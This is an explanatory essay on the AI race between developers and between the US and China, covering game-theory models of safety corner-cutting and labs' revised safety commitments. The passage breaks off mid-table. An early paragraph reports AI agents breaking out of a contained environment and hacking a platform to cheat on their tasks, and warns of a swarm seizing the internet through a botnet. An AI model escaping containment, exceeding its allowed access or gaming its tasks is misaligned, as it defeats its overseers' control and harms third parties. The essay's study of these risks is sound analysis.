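# The race between AI developers and the choice between competing and avoiding catastrophe

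## What is the AI race, and what choice is it said to force?

The AI race is the competition among companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Each competitor gains much by being first and can move faster by taking less care. This worries many researchers and, by their own account, the heads of several of the competing companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey written as a textbook chapter, lists race dynamics among the "risk amplifiers". According to Grey and Segerie, competition makes every other danger from AI more likely and worse, because developers under pressure release systems before testing them adequately.

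### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone, is AI that matches humans at most of that work.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern system on a great deal of data and then look at how it behaves, rather than writing its aims into it directly. The Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* gives the example of an AI trained to pick strawberries. It may have learned to pick the nearest red object instead, and its developers would not discover this until it worked somewhere that also grows red peppers.

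Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. An incident in the summer of 2026 showed developers, on a small scale, how that might begin. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their tasks. Nobody was harmed and the economic damage was minimal, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, took the incident very seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

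Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It comes in degrees. For years AI companies have used their models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. In the most extreme form, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human taking part or understanding the work. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that some people expect AI to train a more powerful successor on its own as soon as the summer of 2027. An outside group concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The worry is that a lead of a few months in the race might no longer be small, because if the leader's AI speeds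 up the leader's research, the gap could widen before anyone else closes it.

Two more terms come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. Driving on the right in France is a Nash equilibrium, since no driver gains by switching sides alone. It is not a dominant strategy, because a driver would do better on the left if everyone else drove there, as they do in England. If racing is a dominant strategy for AI developers, a developer will race even when it is certain that its rivals will hold back (the prisoner's dilemma). If racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, a developer will be willing to hold back, provided it trusts the others to do so (the trust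 dilemma).

### Two races, one inside the other

The leading American AI developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete for customers, investors and one another's researchers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue in November at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Anthropic had committed to spend $895 billion on computing power, and OpenAI $750 billion. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, which compete with each other and with the American companies.

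Beyond this commercial contest, the governments of the United States and China are competing over AI, which each sees as a source of economic and military strength. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chips are the main thing developers need in quantity to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

Each contest gives people in the other a reason to hurry. An American company asked to slow down can point to its American rivals, and if they all agreed to slow down, it could still point to China. By 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had both warned Congress that regulation would slow American companies to China's benefit. American companies also influence Chinese developers, who draw on American work. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on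 the outputs of someone else's. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls and blamed unauthorised distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals were catching up.

### How close the competitors are

The AI race is close, by most accounts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) estimated in November that the leading US firms are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The scoreboard Parekh compiled that month fits this estimate well for the two American leaders, whose best models tied at 174 points on his measure of capability.

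Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, independently measured the gap between Chinese and US models by comparing performance instead of counting months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Chinese models had trailed by 10% to 15% on average over the previous twelve months. The gap was 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, when Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding (programming that the AI carries out over many steps by itself). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% by October, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an incentive to report a small gap.

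These percentages do not translate into months, because a shortfall of 6% might be a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising. They do support the view that the lead is short and shrinking. Estimates of the gap in time have shrunk too. In 2023 the Harvard International Review put Chinese language models one to three years behind. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has since put the gap at about six months, according to *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project place all the big companies in both countries "within a year or so of each other". The project's *Why America Wins* attributes this to the industry's poor secrecy, since a rival can learn a lot by talking to a model, reading the papers about it, or hiring someone who helped to build it. Compared with these estimates, Amodei's 6 to 12 months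 is, if anything, on the long side.

All such figures call for caution. Any single percentage depends on which tests went into it, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Public rankings also cover only public models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones in house. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* notes that the two governments and the companies have little incentive to disclose their progress or difficulties.

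*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that today's gap between American and Chinese models reflects American companies working at full speed. An American government considering a slowdown needs to know how large the gap would be during one. That depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown, from its own chips, talent and data, and how much derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American companies slowed, only the progress derived from the United States would slow with them.

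A race can start even if the competitors misjudge the gap between them. In the late 1950s, American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles and built more of their own to catch up. By the early 1960s, it was clear that the United States had been ahead all along.

### The argument in five steps

People who think that the race leaves developers with only bad options usually have something like this in mind:

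1. Superintelligence could be catastrophic if its developers build it carelessly.
2. Care costs time or resources.
3. A developer that slows down alone loses ground and does not remove the danger, because its rivals carry on.
4. Slowing down together needs an agreement that is hard to reach and hard to check.
5. So each developer must either compete dangerously or fall behind.

Catastrophe here can mean harm from which humanity could recover or harm from which it never could. Grey and Segerie call the first "catastrophic", meaning harm on the scale of a tenth of the world's population, and the second "existential". The argument works with either, even if the harm is unlikely, because a modest chance of it is enough to make carelessness too risky for the world as a whole.

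Care takes time because someone has to work out how to keep each new generation of AI safe before developers build it. If time runs out first, they fail. Handing the safety research to AI systems helps, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that those systems need time too. Some precautions take little time, and the best-known American safety laws have fairly light requirements. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would have the biggest companies disclose the internal document that sets out what their models may and may not do, which wouldn't lose any of them the race. The dilemma is about precautions that slow a company down much more, such as holding a finished model back for months or moving scarce chips from training to safety research.

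A developer with a larger lead has more time for caution. A company that is a year ahead can spend part of that year on caution and still finish first, while a company that is three weeks ahead cannot. Much of the debate is therefore about how far apart the developers are.

Anthropic's early history is often cited as an example of what a company loses by slowing alone. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled that his company released its chatbot later than OpenAI released ChatGPT to avoid "kick[ing] off a race", and that this hurt it commercially. The race began anyway. But the claim that a unilateral pause (one developer or state slowing or stopping while its rivals continue) achieves nothing has serious critics. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional version in which a company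 stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. Such a company risks losing some months of its lead, but it might prompt others to pause. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown by American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

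Connor Martin, a national security specialist, thinks the AI companies see themselves in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" over slowing down together. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Between states, that assurance would have to come from verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

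Someone who accepts all four premises might still doubt the conclusion. "Hard to reach" is weaker than "impossible", and there are many options between full speed and stopping completely. The last step follows only if every partial measure, whether taken by one developer or several, would either fail to reduce the danger or set them back more than they could bear.

### Where the argument came from

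The best-known early version of this worry is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes how a project that fears being overtaken may spend less on safety. Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what the winner might gain. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of it as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The prospect of a rival gaining that much power would explain why finishing second looks so unattractive.

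OpenAI raised the same worry in its 2018 Charter, writing that it feared a late-stage race to AGI with no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a rival project with good values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In principle, this offers a way out of the dilemma, but it depends on one developer agreeing that another is both ahead and trustworthy.

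In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. If the laboratories would not, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories did not pause. Elon Musk signed the letter, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

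Amodei thinks slowing or stopping AI development "made little sense back then", in 2023, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he supported slowing down, but still not stopping. That summer, an open letter called for the means to pace automated AI development, or limit its speed without halting it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*. Amodei published his own call in September, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him.

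His essay opens with its own dilemma. If careful people do not build AI, humanity loses the benefits or the technology ends up "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but if they build it too fast, they are reckless. Anthropic has looked for a middle way, which he calls a "race to the top". The idea is that a company shows it can be careful and still succeed, and its competitors copy it to win over the same recruits and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to run this race to the top, and so draws others into both races.

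### Too hard, or a bad idea?

In the five steps, the obstacle to slowing down together is that an agreement is hard to reach. Amodei also objects to the consequences of an agreement to stop. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely.

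These are separate claims, and the reasons mostly support the second. Great benefits make a pause less desirable, but they do not make it infeasible. The point about authoritarian states is trickier, because it assumes that those states would keep developing AI. It is a strong objection to a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one to a pause that China has joined and that others can verify, since nobody would then build AI first. Amodei himself leaves room for cooperation, since his plan has the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

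Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favors a pause even though he accepts that a deal may fail. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His reason is that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead.

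Other people would want to win even if an agreement were easy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that those who have superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those who do not. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in developing AI because the leaders will shape the rules that govern it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* treats this as an article of faith more than a finding. Better verification would reassure people who think a deal is too hard to police, but it would not settle this disagreement or persuade people who think the right side ought to win.

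## Why would racing make developers take more risk?

If a developer takes extra time to be careful, a rival could finish first. Without rivals, it would have good reason to take that time, since a catastrophe would hurt it along with everyone else.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this trade-off. Much of the later work on AI races extends or disputes it.

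### A race in one round

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

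The maximum µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by going from the lowest possible ability to the highest. If µ is 10, it gains a tenth of that.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

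In the simplest version of the model, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought this described AI research fairly well, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one team considers trimming its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its score goes up by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. How much is that worth? If the team wins, its AI works with probability s, so winning is worth s on average. If a rival wins, the rival's AI also works with probability s, but the team gets only 1 − e, so losing is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, and trimming gains the team

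ε × se/µ.

Trimming also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. This costs it

ε × 1/n.

While the gain is larger than the cost, every team has a reason to trim. The Nash equilibrium is where the two are equal, at se/µ = 1/n, or

s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety (s = 1) and there is no risk. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

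Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its expected payoff rises by 0.8ε because it is more likely to win, and falls by 0.5ε because winning is more likely to end in disaster. Both teams therefore reduce safety. Winning becomes less valuable as the risk of disaster grows, so they stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the probability of disaster is 50%.

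The teams get nothing in return for this risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in its version of the model, each team is still as likely to win as any other, averaged over capabilities. In the example, each team wins half the time whether both are completely careful or both are half careful, but the race gives each an average payoff of 0.25 instead of the 0.5 they would get with complete care.

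### What the teams know about each other

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. The same balance of gain and cost applies, except that a team with capability x now has its own chance of winning, namely the chance that all its rivals are weaker. In equilibrium it chooses

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Strong teams are more careful than weak ones, and the most capable team always wins. As long as µ is below en − e + 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

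If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Call the gap between them ∆. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to drop its own safety to just under s − ∆. Winning that way is worth s − ∆ to it, and staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s = ∆/e,

which is as much safety as the leader can afford without tempting the runner-up to overtake. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so the overall risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is no larger than e. For larger µ the formula has an extra term, because a leader that is far enough ahead is already completely safe and can't become any safer.

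For µ = 1, these formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

### Enmity, numbers and information

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, because a team that minds losing less has less to gain from cutting corners. Enmity here doesn't require dislike. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that it can be high between old rivals, but also when the technology is so powerful that losing would be very harmful. States don't cut many corners to be first with a slightly better fighter jet. If the winner of the AI race could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, enmity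 would be high even between competitors that otherwise get along.

Adding teams usually increases the risk. When nobody knows anyone's capability, each team is less likely to win if there are more teams, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting safety precautions stays the same. When capabilities are public, having more teams makes it more likely that the top two are close in capability, which gives the leader less room to be careful.

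The exception arises when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Then only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This is a weak argument for more competitors, since the risk is already low wherever the exception applies. At µ = 1, the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

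More surprisingly, giving the teams information never reduces the risk below its level when they know nothing. Teams that know they are strong use part of their advantage to be safer. This brings everyone's scores closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety. With two teams at e = 1, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.5, the level every team chooses when they know nothing, and all weaker teams choose less.

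Learning about rivals as well can lower or raise the risk. A runner-up that can see it is far behind gives up, and the leader can then be careful. If the two are close, both know that a little less safety could decide the race. At e = 0.5 the first effect is larger, so public information is safer than private. At e = 1 public and private information are equally dangerous in the table, and for larger µ public information is more dangerous.

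### What the model leaves out

In this model, any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, which is why the table contains a zero. In reality, nobody knows how to make superintelligence completely safe at any speed. If even the most careful project had a 10% chance of disaster, every success would be worth 10% less to everyone. The teams would choose the same safety levels as before, but the zero in the table would become 0.10. The model also leaves out the option of not building the AI, which would matter a great deal if the remaining risk were large.

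Racing pressures developers to cut corners on safety if a dollar or a chip spent on safety adds less speed than it would elsewhere. This can be true even though some safety work makes a product better and customers will pay for that. The argument therefore doesn't require the stronger assumption that every gain in safety slows a team down by an equal amount.

The model also assumes a single round with a single winner, and that the losers never build anything dangerous. In practice, the leading AI companies have all released many systems, often within weeks of each other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but there is no finish line. Companies in such a race still have a reason to hurry, especially if the gaps between them are small, but losing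 one round does them less harm. If one system gave its owner a lead that no rival could close, the race would again resemble the model.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that the risk rises when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, as when both sides test their technology. Each side has less reason to be careful because some of the danger comes from its rival, which its own care can't reduce. For two ignorant teams at e = 1 and µ = 1, the paper's formula gives a risk of 75% instead of 50% if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's and the higher score always wins. This version seems closer to the truth for companies that release similar models side by side.

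### Customers, courts and regulators

Drug companies also gain a lot by being first, and they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI at the time, asked why AI should be different.

Developing AI carefully takes money and time. A careful developer pays for better data, more testing and research into social effects. It may have to accept a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a speed limit, or give up a lucrative one, such as a facial recognition system that would undermine civil liberties. It may also lose the advantages of being first, which include patents, customers who find switching inconvenient, and first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI,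 the pressure to hurry is weaker than in a race where the winner takes everything.

Companies also benefit from being careful. Customers who can tell which products are safe will pay more for them. Companies that hurt people lose their reputations and get sued, and regulators can fine them or keep their products off the market. For drug companies, these penalties are high enough that skimping on safety is rarely profitable. Competition can still lower their safety standards, but only to a level most people find acceptable.

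All these incentives are weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and often the company and its regulator can't either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A developer that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters moderate accidents better than catastrophes. And a company whose AI suddenly put it years ahead of its rivals might not need to care what its customers thought.

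The drug industry shows that a race to the bottom on safety isn't inevitable, even where speed is worth a lot. But avoiding one took strong regulation and a way to test products before people use them. American AI laws so far mostly require disclosure.

### Races that last many rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when regulation would help. In their model, the race has many rounds, with a small prize in each and a large one at the end. Safe developers pay a cost and move at normal speed. Unsafe ones move v times as fast, but with probability p a setback wipes out everything they have earned. The developers belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than calculating an equilibrium.

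In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers reach it v times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Both would therefore do better by being safe if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/v.

But a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing, and the unsafe one takes the whole prize. Because of this temptation, safe behavior spreads only if the risk is considerably higher:

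p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful without being told to, so regulation changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful but aren't, so regulation helps. Below 33%, according to Han and his co-authors, regulation does harm because it delays benefits that are worth the risk. In a long race, where the final prize is far away, developers can be more careful than is good for them as a group.

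Those benefits are only the developers' own, however, so by this measure a technology with a 30% chance of killing everyone would fall in the zone where regulation does harm. Han and colleagues got the same thresholds when the setback hits all the competitors, but they still didn't count harm to people outside the race. The thresholds make sense for a failed product that ruins its maker, but governments shouldn't use them to decide how much risk of a global catastrophe to allow.

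*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Each state learns partly by luck, so the one that is behind may catch up.

In the 2013 model with public information, close races are the dangerous ones, but in this model the danger depends on the laggard. If the laggard has little chance of winning, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the danger grows only if it catches up. If it badly wants to win and its current technology might work, it takes the risk of using it. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Both are then safer if the laggard catches up, because it can compete with a version of the technology that it understands.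 *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that volunteers in a laboratory game also chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

A longer American lead would not necessarily be safer. It might make Chinese developers more willing to take risks, unless the lead were so long that they gave up.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. If an improvement reduced the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16%, both states would go ahead, and a disaster would become more likely overall. A large enough improvement would still help, because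 even repeated attempts are safe if each carries almost no risk. When enmity is high, small improvements help more often, because the states would deploy the dangerous version anyway.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that, unlike the developers in the two models above, can race, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that the firms don't affect, and both risk ruin whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, and pacing, where the firms advance no faster than safety knowledge allows, is the only one when the danger is high. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, so the same two firms might race or pace themselves depending on what each expects the other to do.

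Pacing together is worth more to the firms than racing together only if the yearly rate of disaster from racing is greater than the yearly profit growth that racing adds. If racing made both firms' profits grow ten percentage points faster, they would prefer to pace only if racing carried a risk of more than about 10% a year. The threshold is this high because the firms in the model care only about their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about everyone else would slow down at a lower risk.

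### Is it safer not to know?

Emery-Xu and his co-authors returned to the finding that information raises the risk. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. They added luck. In their version a team's chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the 2013 model returns. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar formula for two states that choose between racing and a moratorium.

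More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In less decisive ones, luck will probably determine the winner, so developers have little reason to give up safety for a small lead. Knowing nobody's capability is still never riskier than knowing only one's own. But in the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only when decisiveness (m) is above 6. Below that, it is safer for states to know their rivals' capabilities.

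Their historical examples fit both halves of this result. During the missile scare of the late 1950s, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States could not check. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information might have prevented that race. But the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans exactly how close the competition was, and they sped up. The examples illustrate the model more than they test it, because the researchers picked them knowing how each had turned out.

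In a single round, a team can use what it learns about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. In a longer race, it can also use that information to notice when a rival has stopped holding back, and respond. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. This is a realistic worry, since the leading laboratories have stronger models than the public can see.

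Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considered complete openness, in which laboratories publish all their findings about capabilities at once. This removes the race, because nobody can get ahead. Each laboratory's research also moves all the others forward, so it has to take into account all the danger it adds. In Gan's model, the laboratories then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real openness would be far less complete, since publication takes time and companies keep some work secret. Openness would also give foreign rivals the findings.

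So the 2013 warning about information holds only for a single-round race in which a small lead decides the outcome and the competitors would hate to lose. Otherwise, there is a good argument for giving rivals more information about each other.

### How many companies, and how fast?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total budget among more companies shifts more of it to speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company might rationally do this if it expected a rival's AI to be even worse for it than its own.

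Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that companies can release AI too early in order to be first, but can also wait too long, hoping that a rival will try the technology and reveal its dangers. They are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar, as they tend to be in the AI industry, where companies copy one another.

Gan estimated the loss of time with a model of the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three together, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. If the only rule were that every laboratory use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times as much as before, the risk would still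 be 54%. Time matters more in this model than the share of computing power used for safety because safety research accumulates month by month, and some of it needs no extra computing power.

Gan gives two reasons why laboratories hurry. First, a laboratory that speeds up adds to a danger that all three share, but it considers only its own part of the loss. Second, speeding up improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. Without the prize, most of the difference in risk between racing and following the common rule would disappear. Each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, provided that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same.

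In the model, a single laboratory that halved its research effort would finish only about four months later, in 22 months instead of 18, because computing power doubles every six months and a slower laboratory does more of its work on better hardware. But four months is longer than the usual gap between the leading American companies.

### Direction and size

These models are most useful for working out whether a change would raise or lower risk. In the 2013 model and both later models of rival states, greater enmity raises risk or leaves it unchanged. Extra competitors usually add risk. A closer race or better information can raise or lower it, depending on factors such as how desperate the trailing competitor is and how much a small lead is worth. Anyone who wants to reduce the danger could therefore start by making it less bad to lose.

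The models can't measure the actual danger because their probabilities, which run from 0 to 83% in the table, depend on numbers that nobody has observed. There is no measure of the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, and no single scale for weighing a company's talent against its precautions.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the strength of competition in his model until the laboratories raced at that speed. He calls the result a scenario, not an estimate. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of competition in his model would make the laboratories choose the pace he assumed. People who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 75% could agree that competition makes developers less careful, but still disagree about how much safety is worth giving up to win.

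## Have AI companies cut safety work because of competition?

To show that competition has made a company less careful, someone has to establish both that the company did less for safety than it otherwise would have and that its rivals were the reason. Most of the evidence supports only one of these. Anthropic has said openly that competition led it to weaken a promise, but that doesn't establish that its safety work got weaker. OpenAI's monitoring plainly failed in the summer of 2026, but nobody has shown that competition contributed.

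### Promises that depend on rivals

Each leading developer has published a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

Some of the early promises made no exception for what rivals might do. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to build bigger models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. In a letter of August 2026, which Mowshowitz reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, US Senator Bernie Sanders quoted both promises and a similar one from OpenAI, and asked the companies to keep them.

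OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached a "critical" level of danger until it had strong safeguards. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as revised that April, says the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions when it announced this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also tell the public about the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

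Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day or so. The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little risk. The last condition would still require OpenAI to be more careful than the company it was responding to. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. The clause is evidence that the company expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but not that it has cut any.

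In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August it announced plans to revise the framework.

Google included a similar clause in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it has since revised. It wrote that some precautions benefit society much less if only one company takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The wording was looser than OpenAI's in that Google did not promise to announce a change or to stay more careful than its least careful rival.

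Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this commitment had backed the old policy, which set out levels of capability and the precautions each would require to keep risk acceptable.

Anthropic named competition as a reason for changing its promise. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one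 would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the promise in anticipation of the problem.

Competition was probably not the only cause. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a new model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. A promise to pause at a threshold is hard to keep if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Still, a company without rivals could have responded to that uncertainty by waiting.

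The July version contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
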